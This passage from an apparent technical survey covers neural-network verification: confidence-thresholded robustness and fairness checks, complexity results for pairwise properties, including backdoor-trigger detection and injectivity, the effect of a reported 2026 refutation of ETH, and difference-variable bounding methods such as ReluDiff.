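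The method works with the lower bound, so it may underestimate the confidence but never overestimates it. To find the largest possible error, let a = e^(M − z_i), which is at most 1 for the winning class. The upper and lower bounds are then 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). The gap between them is widest at a = 1/√(n − 1), and the straight segments add up to 2δ, so the error is at most:

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

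The soundness theorem subtracts this error from the threshold. If the approximate network has no violating pair above confidence κ − b, the real network has none above κ. This holds because any input with real confidence above κ has approximate confidence above κ − b, so the check includes it. The theorem also requires approximate confidence above 1/2, which ensures that the approximate and real networks choose the same class. To cover every input with real confidence above κ, κ − b must therefore be at least 1/2.

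| Classes | Error bound b | Lowest threshold the theorem can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2δ | 0.5 + 2δ |
| 3 | 0.17 + 2δ | 0.67 + 2δ |
| 5 | 0.33 + 2δ | 0.83 + 2δ |
| 10 | 0.5 + 2δ | none |

Softmax over two classes is exactly a sigmoid, so the only error comes from the segments. With ten classes, κ − b is below 1/2 even for κ = 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The query would also have to include inputs with approximate confidence below 1/2, many of them near the boundaries that the threshold was meant to exclude. Athavale and colleagues restrict the method to networks with two to five outputs.

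### What it proved

They trained one network of up to 50 neurons on each of four public datasets. The German Credit network classifies people as good or bad credit risks, the Adult network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the COMPAS network predicts reoffending, and the Law School network predicts who passes the bar exam. COMPAS has three classes and the others have two. The table shows the fairness results.

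| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10.2 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11.5 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7.4 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18.3 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 25.8 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min 15 s |

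The German Credit proofs are strong, because a threshold of 0.5 excludes only exact ties in a two-class network. The COMPAS proof took about 400 times as long as the search at a threshold of 0.99, and it covers only people for whom the network is more than 99.9 percent confident. The paper doesn't report how many such people there are.

The counterexamples for COMPAS need careful interpretation because the softmax error is about 0.17 for three classes. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on a counterexample for ethnicity, its confidence was 0.969. This shows the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969, while the proof shows it is fair above 0.999. The method can't establish whether the network is fair between these values, so the result at 0.99 may be a false alarm.

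For robustness, they varied the permitted distance between inputs from 0.001 to 1 on German Credit. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75, even at large distances. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest safe threshold, 0.75 to the nearest 0.05. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

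These results are less impressive than they look. A two-class network's confidence falls to 0.5 only at the decision boundary, so robustness just above 0.5 is close to the exact definition, which only constant classifiers satisfy. The networks may be nearly constant. The German Credit network is 71 percent accurate, and about 70 percent of the people in that dataset are good risks. The Adult network is 77 percent accurate, and about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. Always giving the more common answer would be almost as accurate.

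A high threshold can also make a guarantee empty. If German Credit's features run from 0 to 1, a permitted distance of 1 lets every numerical feature take any value. The proof then means no change to these features can alter a decision made with more than 75 percent confidence. This could be true because such decisions are very stable or because the network never makes any. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass verification for this reason, and leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

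### What has followed

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) keeps the confidence threshold but applies it to networks whose neurons are logic gates and whose numerical inputs are strings of bits. It again uses binary search to find the lowest safe threshold, but also checks whether any valid input reaches that confidence. On the Adult dataset, when four or five bits of each numerical feature could flip, no valid input did, so a guarantee above that threshold covers no valid inputs.

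*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) changes both the definition and the verifier. Its symmetric definition counts a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network is confident about both. This suits a lender who sends doubtful cases to a human, because the only serious conflict is then between two automatic decisions.

The two definitions give different results on the loan network. Suppose again that a decision is confident if the score is more than 0.05 from the threshold, but let incomes differ by up to 0.08. With s = 0, the network confidently approves an income of 0.71 and refuses 0.64, which violates the 2024 definition. It meets the symmetric definition because confident refusals end at an income of 0.6 and confident approvals start at 0.7, which are more than 0.08 apart. With s = 1, it also meets the symmetric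 definition, but only because no score in that group exceeds 0.2, so the network never confidently approves anyone.

The new tool, TwoSafe, also replaces the approximate softmax with a simpler linear condition, that the winning score must lead each of the others by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This holds whenever a class has a probability above κ, because every other class then has less than 1 − κ. The condition still admits some decisions with confidence below κ, but far fewer than the approximation does. For ten classes and κ = 0.99, the required lead is about 4.6, which guarantees a confidence of at least 0.92. With the 2024 error bound, the query would have to include confidences down to 0.49.

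TwoSafe bounds the difference between the two runs as that difference passes through the network, which a later section explains. The table compares TwoSafe with the 2024 method on the original definition. Each input may change by 0.001, and each tool can run for two hours. The LHC network classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu gives advice for avoiding aircraft collisions, and HAR recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings.

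| Network | ReLUs | Classes | Threshold | 2024 method | TwoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 7 | 2 | 0.6 | proved in 2.2 s | proved in 1.3 s |
| LHC | 80 | 5 | 0.9 | false alarm | proved in 0.7 s |
| LHC | 80 | 5 | 0.99 | timeout | proved in 2.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.7 | timeout | proved in 6,742 s |
| HAR | 500 | 6 | 0.6 | out of memory | proved in 1.4 s |

The 2024 method performs similarly on the tiny Law School network but fails on all the larger ones. TwoSafe took far less time on HAR than on ACAS Xu even though HAR has more ReLUs, so size isn't the only factor. HAR's training included a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, while ACAS Xu has six hidden layers.

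The ACAS Xu result also covers only the part of the input space where the network reaches the required confidence, and that part may be empty. In a quick test, Athavale and colleagues found such inputs for every network except this one. The symmetric definition helped most with larger input changes. When HAR's inputs could change by 0.01, or 1/200 of the sensor range, TwoSafe proved the symmetric requirement at a threshold of 0.9 in 11 seconds but timed out on the original one. At a threshold of 0.6, it found a pair of inputs that violates even the symmetric requirement.

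## The computational complexity of checking pairs of runs

Complexity theory studies how the work needed in the worst case grows with the size of the input. Noninterference, monotonicity and a simple form of fairness are in the same complexity class as a limit on a single score, even though checking pairs of runs requires a second copy of the network, which can square the number of activation patterns. The problem becomes harder when the property mixes "for all" with "there exists", when the weights are uncertain, or when the network uses curved activation functions.

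### Certificates for violation and compliance

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause has three parts, as in "a or b or not c". A satisfying assignment is the certificate, and it may take very long to find but is quick to check. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

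"Is this network monotone?" is in co-NP because a violating pair proves that the answer is no. For the loan network, the certificate is the pair of incomes 0.9 and 1 with s = 0, which takes two runs to check. Although the inputs are real numbers, a ReLU network that isn't monotone always has a violating pair that doesn't take many digits to write down. This is because once we fix which ReLUs are on in each run, all the conditions on the pair are linear, and a solvable system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients always has a solution that short.

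Nobody knows a type of certificate that is short for every compliant network. Some compliant networks do have short proofs, such as the two-sentence argument that the loan network never favours applicants with s = 1. Listing all activation patterns and proving the requirement for each one also works, but the list can be exponentially long.

There is reason to think no such certificate exists. Checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, which means it is in co-NP and a polynomial-time translation, called a reduction, turns every problem in co-NP into a question about monotonicity. If all monotone networks had short certificates, there would also be short certificates for every problem in co-NP, including short proofs that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. NP and co-NP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

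The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and co-NP, and its levels correspond to alternations between "there exists" and "for all". A problem of the form "is there an a such that every b passes some quick test?" is in the second-level class Σ₂. Swapping the two quantifiers gives the class Π₂. Someone given the right a for a Σ₂ problem still has to prove a claim about every b, and that claim may have no short proof.

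### A network as a formula

Writing the network as a logical formula helps to find the complexity class of a requirement. Wurm (2026) does this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, using the language of real addition. Variables in this language stand for real numbers, which can be added, multiplied by fixed rational constants and compared, but not multiplied by each other. Formulas combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

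The neuron h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5) of the loan network becomes:

(x ≥ 0.5 and h1 = x − 0.5) or (x ≤ 0.5 and h1 = 0)

Each neuron adds one such piece, so the formula for a network grows in proportion to the network's size. The same construction works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, including step functions.

Noninterference then becomes one sentence about two runs: for all x, s, s′, h1, h2, f, h1′, h2′ and f′, if h1, h2 and f are the values in the run on (x, s), and h1′, h2′ and f′ are the values in the run on (x, s′), then f = f′. The inputs determine the hidden values, so the sentence can quantify over them with "for all" and needs no "there exists".

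Wurm combines this with Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem that deciding sentences of real addition with a fixed number k of quantifier blocks is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. A block is a series of quantifiers of the same kind. The class is co-NP for one "for all" block and Σ₂ for a "there exists" block followed by a "for all" block. The level depends on how often the kind of quantifier changes, not on how many variables or runs there are. "For every run and every other run" is a single block, just like "for every run", so any ∀∀ requirement on a ReLU network is in co-NP if its conditions are linear.

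The same holds for k-safety properties with any fixed k, because k inputs are still a short certificate.

### Why the three properties are co-NP-complete

Membership in co-NP only limits how hard a problem can be. To show that the problem really is that hard, Wurm translates 3-SAT into questions about networks. One small network does most of the work. For a formula with m clauses, it works as follows:

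1. Each logical variable a gets an input z_a, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. The literal a gets the value 2z_a − 1, and the literal "not a" gets 1 − 2z_a, both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At most one of the two is above zero, and at z_a = 0.5 both are zero.
3. Each clause gets the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1.
4. M is the sum over all clauses, and the output is g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

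On inputs of 0 and 1, M counts the satisfied clauses, so g is 1 if all clauses are satisfied and 0 otherwise. For inputs in between, suppose we round each one to 0 or 1, with 0.5 going to 0. Any clause that is false after rounding had the value 0 before, so M was at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. If the formula has no solution, M therefore never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it has a solution, g is 1 at that solution and 0 when every input is 0.5.

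The network is small. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs about 1,200 neurons, and the translation takes linear time.

If every input is secret, noninterference requires the output to be constant. The network g is constant exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast checker for noninterference would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

In the other direction, noninterference reduces to network equivalence, the question of whether two networks compute the same function. For the loan network, we define two networks on the inputs x, s and s′:

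- N1(x, s, s′) = f(x, s)
- N2(x, s, s′) = f(x, s′)

N1 and N2 are each a copy of the original network that ignores one input. They are equivalent exactly when changing the secret never changes the score. Here N1(0.8, 0, 1) = 0.3 and N2(0.8, 0, 1) = 0.1, so they are not equivalent. The construction works for every activation function, so any tool that decides equivalence can also decide noninterference without changes to its solver.

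**Monotonicity.** Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and asks whether the following network is monotone in t:

ReLU(g(z) − t)

If the formula has no solution, g is zero everywhere, so the output is always zero and never falls. If the formula has a solution, g(z) = c > 0 for some z. With z fixed, the output is c at t = 0 and zero at t = c, so raising t lowers the output. The network is thus monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution. Wurm had already shown, in work on rules extracted from networks, that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete, but the new proof builds the network explicitly and uses only ReLUs.

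**Counterfactual fairness.** Wurm's version is the group-flip query from the previous section. This time t is the protected attribute, and a flip replaces t with 1 − t. The network has two outputs and chooses the class with the larger one:

- first output: 1
- second output: 2 − 2·ReLU(g(z) + t − 1)

At t = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, and the network predicts the second class because its output is 2 and the first class's is 1. At t = 1, the second output is 2 − 2g(z), which is 0 at any solution of the formula, so the network predicts the first class there. If the formula has no solution, the network predicts the second class on every input.

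Checking a limit on a single score is also co-NP-complete, so adding a second run doesn't change the complexity class. It can still make a solver take much longer, since complexity classes don't reflect a doubling of the input size.

These are worst-case results, based on networks built from logical formulas that look nothing like credit scorers. Adding a little noise to such networks may not remove the hard cases. For exact checks on single runs, Wurm reports a result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that even if every weight receives small random noise, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. The noise is added to a worst-case network, though, so trained networks may still be easier to check.

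### What does raise the class

#### Alternating quantifiers

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, which forces a class chosen by the attacker. A network has a trigger if there exists a patch such that all inputs containing it get that class, so checking for a trigger is an ∃∀ question.

The loan network has something like a trigger if we treat income as the patch and allow only multiples of 0.1. An income of 0.7 gives a score of 0.2 in both groups, so the lender approves the loan whatever s is. Confirming this takes two runs, one for each group. Confirming a trigger for an image requires a proof that covers all possible values of the other pixels.

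Wurm proves that trigger detection is Σ₂-complete for ReLU networks when the patch values come from a finite list. The proof reuses the clause-counting network M. The patch sets some of the logical variables, and the classifier predicts the target class whenever M's output is below m − 0.5. A trigger is then a setting of those variables that makes the formula false for every setting of the rest. So no method that makes polynomially many calls to an ordinary robustness verifier can decide every case, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Tools that search for triggers have to guess candidates, and a failed search doesn't prove that no trigger exists.

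Wurm's construction depends on the finite list of patch values. Many tools instead search over continuous values so that they can follow gradients. In the construction, a patch value of 0.5 sets both a variable and its negation to zero, which no true-or-false value can do. For the formula "u or not u or u", which is always true, this makes a clean network appear to have a trigger. Wurm suggests that something similar may explain why such tools sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It is not known whether the continuous problem is also Σ₂-hard.

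Several other questions about a network's safety or ownership also have alternating quantifiers. For those in the table, Wurm proves only that the class given is an upper bound.

| Question | Quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small change alter the decision on every input? | for every input, there is a change | Π₂ |
| Can a thief remove a watermark without affecting normal use? | there is a network that agrees on every normal input | Σ₂, if its weights have limited precision |
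| Can changing at most k weights make the network safe? | there is a change that works for every input | Σ₂, if the new weights come from a finite grid |

#### Uncertain weights

If the weights can vary, the complexity class rises even without alternating quantifiers. Hardware faults can corrupt stored weights, and analog chips reproduce every weight only approximately, so one may ask whether some weights within the tolerance, together with some input, produce an unsafe output. Both quantifiers are "there exists", so the pattern so far would suggest that the problem is in NP.

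But the formula now multiplies unknowns, so it is no longer one of real addition. Suppose the loan network's weight of 0.2 on s becomes an unknown w, and its weight of 2 on h2 becomes an unknown v. The score then contains the term v·w·s, a product of three unknowns. Deeper networks produce longer products. The matching complexity class is ∃ℝ, the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger. A solution may consist of irrational numbers, so it is no longer obvious that writing one down gives a short certificate.

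Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without any activation function. With fixed weights, such a network is a linear map plus a constant, and the standard verification questions about it are in P. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerances shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights. The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do, and the case where every weight is used only once is open.

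#### Smooth activations

Curved activation functions also let networks multiply. If a neuron can square its input, a network can multiply two values u and v, since 2uv = (u + v)² − u² − v². Wurm's reductions carry over to all activation functions for which the basic reachability question, whether a network can produce an output in a given set, is ∃ℝ-hard. These include every nonlinear polynomial and the usual sigmoid functions. For these functions, monotonicity, noninterference and counterfactual fairness are ∀ℝ-hard, where ∀ℝ is to ∃ℝ as co-NP is to NP.

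Single-run checks on the same networks are just as hard, so the difficulty again doesn't come from comparing two runs. The result does show why it helped Athavale and colleagues to replace the sigmoid with straight segments, which kept the problem in co-NP.

Rounding can also raise the complexity class. Wurm cites Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who studied networks that compute with fixed-point or floating-point numbers. Verifying these networks is PSPACE-complete when the specifications are written at the level of bits, and PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

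### Which tolerance needs another quantifier

Exact noninterference is rarely realistic for a trained network, because if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will probably depend on it a little. Wurm argues that users want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. He places this requirement one level higher, in Π₂, which is correct for the formula he chose, but a more direct formula stays in co-NP.

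Wurm's formula, output indistinguishability, compares two sets of inputs, A1 and A2. It requires that for every input in either set there is an input in the other whose output differs by at most δ, or equivalently that the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs is at most δ. The "there is" makes this a ∀∃ formula. Wurm proves that checking it is in Π₂ and conjectures that the problem is Π₂-complete, so even for this formula nobody has shown that the higher level is necessary.

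The direct formula keeps the public input the same in both runs and allows a small difference in the output:

for all x, s and s′: |f(x, s) − f(x, s′)| ≤ δ

This is still a single "for all" block with linear conditions, so it is in co-NP. It is also co-NP-hard. If every input of the network g is secret and δ is 0.5, the requirement holds exactly when the formula behind g has no solution, because otherwise g outputs both 0 and 1.

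The two formulas give different results on the loan network. The score farthest from the other group's range is 0.4, which is 0.2 above the highest score for s = 1, so output indistinguishability holds for δ = 0.2. But at an income of 0.9, the two groups' scores are 0.4 and 0, so the direct formula requires δ = 0.4.

The difference can be much larger. For example, a network with two ReLUs can output |x − s|, which is x in the group with s = 0 and 1 − x in the group with s = 1. Both groups have scores from 0 to 1, so output indistinguishability holds even for δ = 0. But an applicant with an income of 1 scores 1 if s = 0 and 0 if s = 1, so anyone who knows that income can infer the secret s from the score.

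The direct formula is therefore stronger and in a lower complexity class. It implies output indistinguishability between the two groups, since each applicant's partner is the applicant with the same income and the other value of s. Output indistinguishability is useful when inputs have no natural pairing, for example when A1 contains the kind of records a network was trained on and A2 contains others. Wurm describes it as a strong guarantee against an observer who sees only outputs. But it compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur, so the observer can still make a good guess about the group from an output that is common in one and rare in the other.

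Wurm's paper contains another problem with a tolerance over pairs that stays in co-NP. This problem, inversion, concerns how much an output reveals about the input, and is to decide whether every two inputs with outputs in a given region lie within δ of each other. In the loan network, a score of at least 0.3 occurs only for s = 0 and incomes from 0.8 to 1, so anyone who sees such a score learns the group exactly and the income to within 0.2. For privacy, the answer should be no for small δ. The problem is co-NP-complete for all the usual distance measures, including Euclidean distance, which isn't linear.

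### Injectivity

A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Users need injectivity when they have to recover the input from the output, as in some generative models. It is also a requirement on pairs, and it is close to the opposite of noninterference, because two different inputs with the same output violate it.

The hidden layer of the loan network isn't injective, since all applicants with incomes up to 0.5 get h1 = h2 = 0. A layer with the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is injective, because one of the two outputs always equals |x|, and which one it is gives the sign of x. In general, a ReLU layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every region of the input space, the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d dimensions. If they don't, the input can move in some direction without changing the output.

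Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that checking injectivity is co-NP-complete even for a single layer. The certificate for a "no" answer is a set of active neurons whose weights don't span the space. For the hardness proof, they start from a directed graph and give each node i an input x_i, with one node's value fixed at 0. An arc from i to j becomes the neuron ReLU(x_i − x_j). For any choice of distinct inputs, the inactive neurons belong to arcs that lead from a smaller value to a larger one, and such arcs can't form a cycle. Each active neuron outputs the difference between its two nodes' values. These differences determine all the inputs exactly when the arcs of the active neurons connect the whole graph. The layer therefore fails to be injective exactly when removing some acyclic set of arcs disconnects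 the graph, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard.

The same paper contains an algorithm that is fast when the layer has few inputs. Checking every region takes about m^d steps for m neurons and d inputs, apart from polynomial factors. At each step, the new algorithm finds at most d + 1 neurons, at least one of which is active wherever a violation is still possible, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds a dimension to the span of the active neurons' weight vectors, so they span the whole space after at most d choices, which gives at most (d + 1)^d cases. For 1,000 neurons and three inputs, that is at most 64 cases instead of on the order of a billion.

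Problems with this kind of algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. The running time may grow quickly with one chosen parameter, here the number of inputs d, but for every value of d it grows as the same power of the input size. W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which researchers consider unlikely.

The favorable result for one hidden layer does not extend to deeper networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers fails to be injective is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. They also study the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in output and the change in input over all pairs of inputs, which gives the tightest global-robustness-style bound on score changes. Computing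 it is NP-hard and W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, and with two, so is approximating it within a constant factor. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output, a question about single runs, is also W[1]-hard.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The papers on injectivity also contain more precise lower bounds, but these assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. ETH, from 1999, states that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI released a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the hypothesis, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that followed a month later.

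Two groups of results lose their support:

- For a single layer with d inputs and m neurons, the 2024 paper ruled out any algorithm for injectivity whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than m + d. This had made the simple 2^m method look essentially optimal in terms of m.
- For networks of any fixed depth, the 2026 paper ruled out algorithms that improve substantially on listing all linear regions, which takes about n^d steps for one hidden layer of n neurons. This covered the Lipschitz constant and general verification.

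Neither bound is known to be false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true, and that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. The reductions turn 3-SAT formulas into networks, so a faster 3-SAT solver doesn't give a faster injectivity checker without a compact translation of networks into 3-SAT formulas.

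A slightly weaker version of the first bound survives under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. The new algorithms don't refute it, because they take about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, which is more than the hypothesis rules out. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the hypothesis carries over through any reduction whose output is at most proportional in size to its input. The chain of reductions from 3-SAT to injectivity has this property, so under the Satisfiability Hypothesis no algorithm decides injectivity in 2^((m+d)^(1−ε)) steps. This rules out an exponent of (m + d)^0.99 but not one of (m + d)/log(m + d).

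The second bound needs a different replacement assumption. It came from a reduction from the problem of finding a clique, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another, and the networks in that reduction have a number of inputs proportional to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a new assumption, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, that again rules out substantially faster algorithms for finding cliques. The same reduction would then give the bound for networks. But this hypothesis is only weeks old, and researchers proposed it because the known 3-SAT algorithms don't refute it.

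The NP-hardness and co-NP-completeness results never depended on ETH, and neither did Wurm's results for Σ₂ and ∃ℝ. They are proved by translating one problem into another, and they rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P and NP differ, which is still an open question. ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, but as Molter explains, refuting ETH doesn't show that they are equal. If they do differ, W[1]-hardness still rules out fixed-parameter algorithms, but by itself it doesn't show that listing all regions is close to optimal.

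The new algorithms change nothing for people who run verifiers, because the savings grow extremely slowly. With a million variables, the factor log log n/√log n is still about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms), before counting any hidden constants. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

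## Bounding the difference between two runs

Verifying a pair of runs exactly can take exponential time, so tools for larger networks compute bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Global robustness requires a bound on the difference between the two outputs. Bounding each run separately and then subtracting gives a loose bound on this difference, even when the two inputs are almost the same.

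### Why separate bounds are too loose

For the loan network with s = 0, the task is to bound the difference between the scores of two applicants whose incomes x and x′ differ by at most 0.1.

With separate bounds, h1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and h2 between 0 and 0.1, so each score lies between −0.2 and 0.5, and the two scores could differ by as much as 0.7. This calculation does not use the fact that the incomes are close, so it would give the same bound for any two applicants with s = 0.

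A better method uses difference variables, which track the changes between the two runs directly. Let d = x′ − x, and let Δh1, Δh2 and Δf be the changes in h1, h2 and f from the first run to the second. The constants 0.5 and 0.9 cancel when we subtract, so the input to each ReLU changes by exactly d. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so Δh1 and Δh2 both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Since Δf = Δh1 − 2·Δh2, the scores differ by at most 0.3.

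The true maximum is 0.1, because the score never changes faster than income. The bound of 0.3 is too high because it combines a rise of 0.1 in h1 with a fall of 0.1 in h2. Both neurons take the same income as input, so one can't rise while the other falls.

Splitting on whether h2 is on in each run removes the rest of the error:

- **Off in both runs.** Δh2 is 0, so Δf = Δh1, which is at most 0.1 in size.
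- **On in both runs.** Both incomes are at least 0.9, so h1 is on in both runs too. Then Δh1 = Δh2 = d, and Δf = d − 2d = −d.
- **On only in the second run.** The first income is at most 0.9 and the second is at least 0.9. Since they are at most 0.1 apart, both exceed 0.5, so h1 is on in both runs and Δh1 = d. Meanwhile h2 rises from 0 to x′ − 0.9, which is between 0 and d. So Δf = d − 2(x′ − 0.9) lies between −d and d.
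- **On only in the first run.** The same argument works with the runs exchanged.

The bound is 0.1 in every case. The second case works only if the verifier keeps Δh1 and Δh2 as expressions in d. If it replaced them with the range from −0.1 to 0.1, the d's would no longer cancel and the bound would go back to 0.3.

### Difference variables in larger networks

The same calculation works layer by layer in a network of any size. Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output, and let Δz and Δh be their changes between the two runs.

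1. At the input layer, each difference lies between −ε and ε, where ε is the permitted distance between inputs.
2. In an affine layer, z = Wh + b in both runs, so Δz = W·Δh. The constants b cancel, and this step involves no approximation.
3. At a ReLU, Δh = ReLU(z + Δz) − ReLU(z). This is Δz if the neuron is on in both runs, 0 if it is off in both, and otherwise something in between.

The third step needs an approximation, because Δh depends on z as well as Δz. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, enclose all the possibilities between two straight lines. If Δz lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then:

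l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l)

The upper line runs from 0 at Δz = l to u at Δz = u, and the lower line from l to 0. If Δz can't be negative, we set l = 0 and the formula becomes 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz. If it can't be positive, we set u = 0 and get Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0.

In the loan network, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1 for both neurons, so Δh1 and Δh2 each lie between (d − 0.1)/2 and (d + 0.1)/2. Then Δf is at most (d + 0.1)/2 − (d − 0.1) = 0.15 − d/2. This bound is largest at d = −0.1, where it equals 0.2, and the lower bound is −0.2 by symmetry. The lines give a tighter bound than 0.3 without a case split because they preserve part of the connection between the two neurons.

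The benefit of using difference variables grows with depth, since errors from one layer feed into the next. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three ReLUs whose output changes by at most 0.2. They obtained a bound of 2.85 on this change when they replaced the ReLUs in each copy with linear bounds separately, and 0.275 when they used difference variables.

### From compressed networks to pairs of inputs

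Difference variables were first used to compare two networks on the same input, whereas global robustness compares two inputs to the same network. Engineers often compress a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and want to know how much this can change the output. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) therefore compares two networks of the same shape.

The first test in the ReluDiff paper should be trivial: proving that a network gives the same output as an identical copy of itself. Two leading verifiers, DeepPoly and ReluVal, were given the two copies joined into one network. DeepPoly couldn't prove the claim, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second, because every difference between the copies starts at zero and stays there.

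When the weights differ, the change in a neuron's input is the change in the previous layer's values multiplied by the new weights, plus that layer's original values multiplied by the change in the weights. For two runs of one network, the second term is zero, which leaves Δz = W·Δh.

If the bounds are still too loose, ReluDiff cuts the range of one input in half and tries again on each half. It chooses the input that seems to contribute most to the difference between the outputs, which may not be the input that most influences the outputs. For one property of 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff checked about 66,000 pieces of the input space, while ReluVal checked more than 66 million. Paulsen and colleagues also tested 842 properties of networks whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits, allowing 30 minutes for each property. ReluDiff proved 745, ReluVal 413 and DeepPoly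 322.

Wang and colleagues applied difference variables to global robustness. Their encoding connects the two copies of the network at every neuron, while the plain product network connects them only at the inputs and outputs. The method works through the network a few layers at a time to keep each calculation small, and treats the ReLUs with the loosest bounds exactly.

The 2017 Reluplex paper introduced this definition of global robustness. Its verifier could check the property in principle, but in practice only for tiny networks. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the running time rises, using a later version of Reluplex and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact method that adds an on/off variable for every ReLU to a linear program. The table gives the time to bound the largest change in output over the whole input domain. The first four networks predict fuel consumption,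 and the last one recognises handwritten digits.

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Difference variables | Largest change in output | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.058 | 0.066 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.045 | 0.073 |
| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.52 | 1.52 |

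Nobody knows the exact values for the two largest networks. Each lies between the "at least" figure, which comes from a search for bad inputs near the dataset's examples, and the certified bound. For the digit network, the certified bound is about three times the "at least" figure.

A loose bound can still be good enough. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another and uses a network to estimate the distance from camera images. An analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. On the image dataset, the network was off by at most 0.073, and the verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The sum, 0.1298, is within the limit. However, only the 0.0568 bound is proved. The 0.073 is the largest error on a finite set of images, so an unusual image could still break the guarantee.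 In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with perturbations of up to 2/255, the error stayed within the limit. With perturbations of 10/255, about 17 percent of simulations reached an unsafe state.

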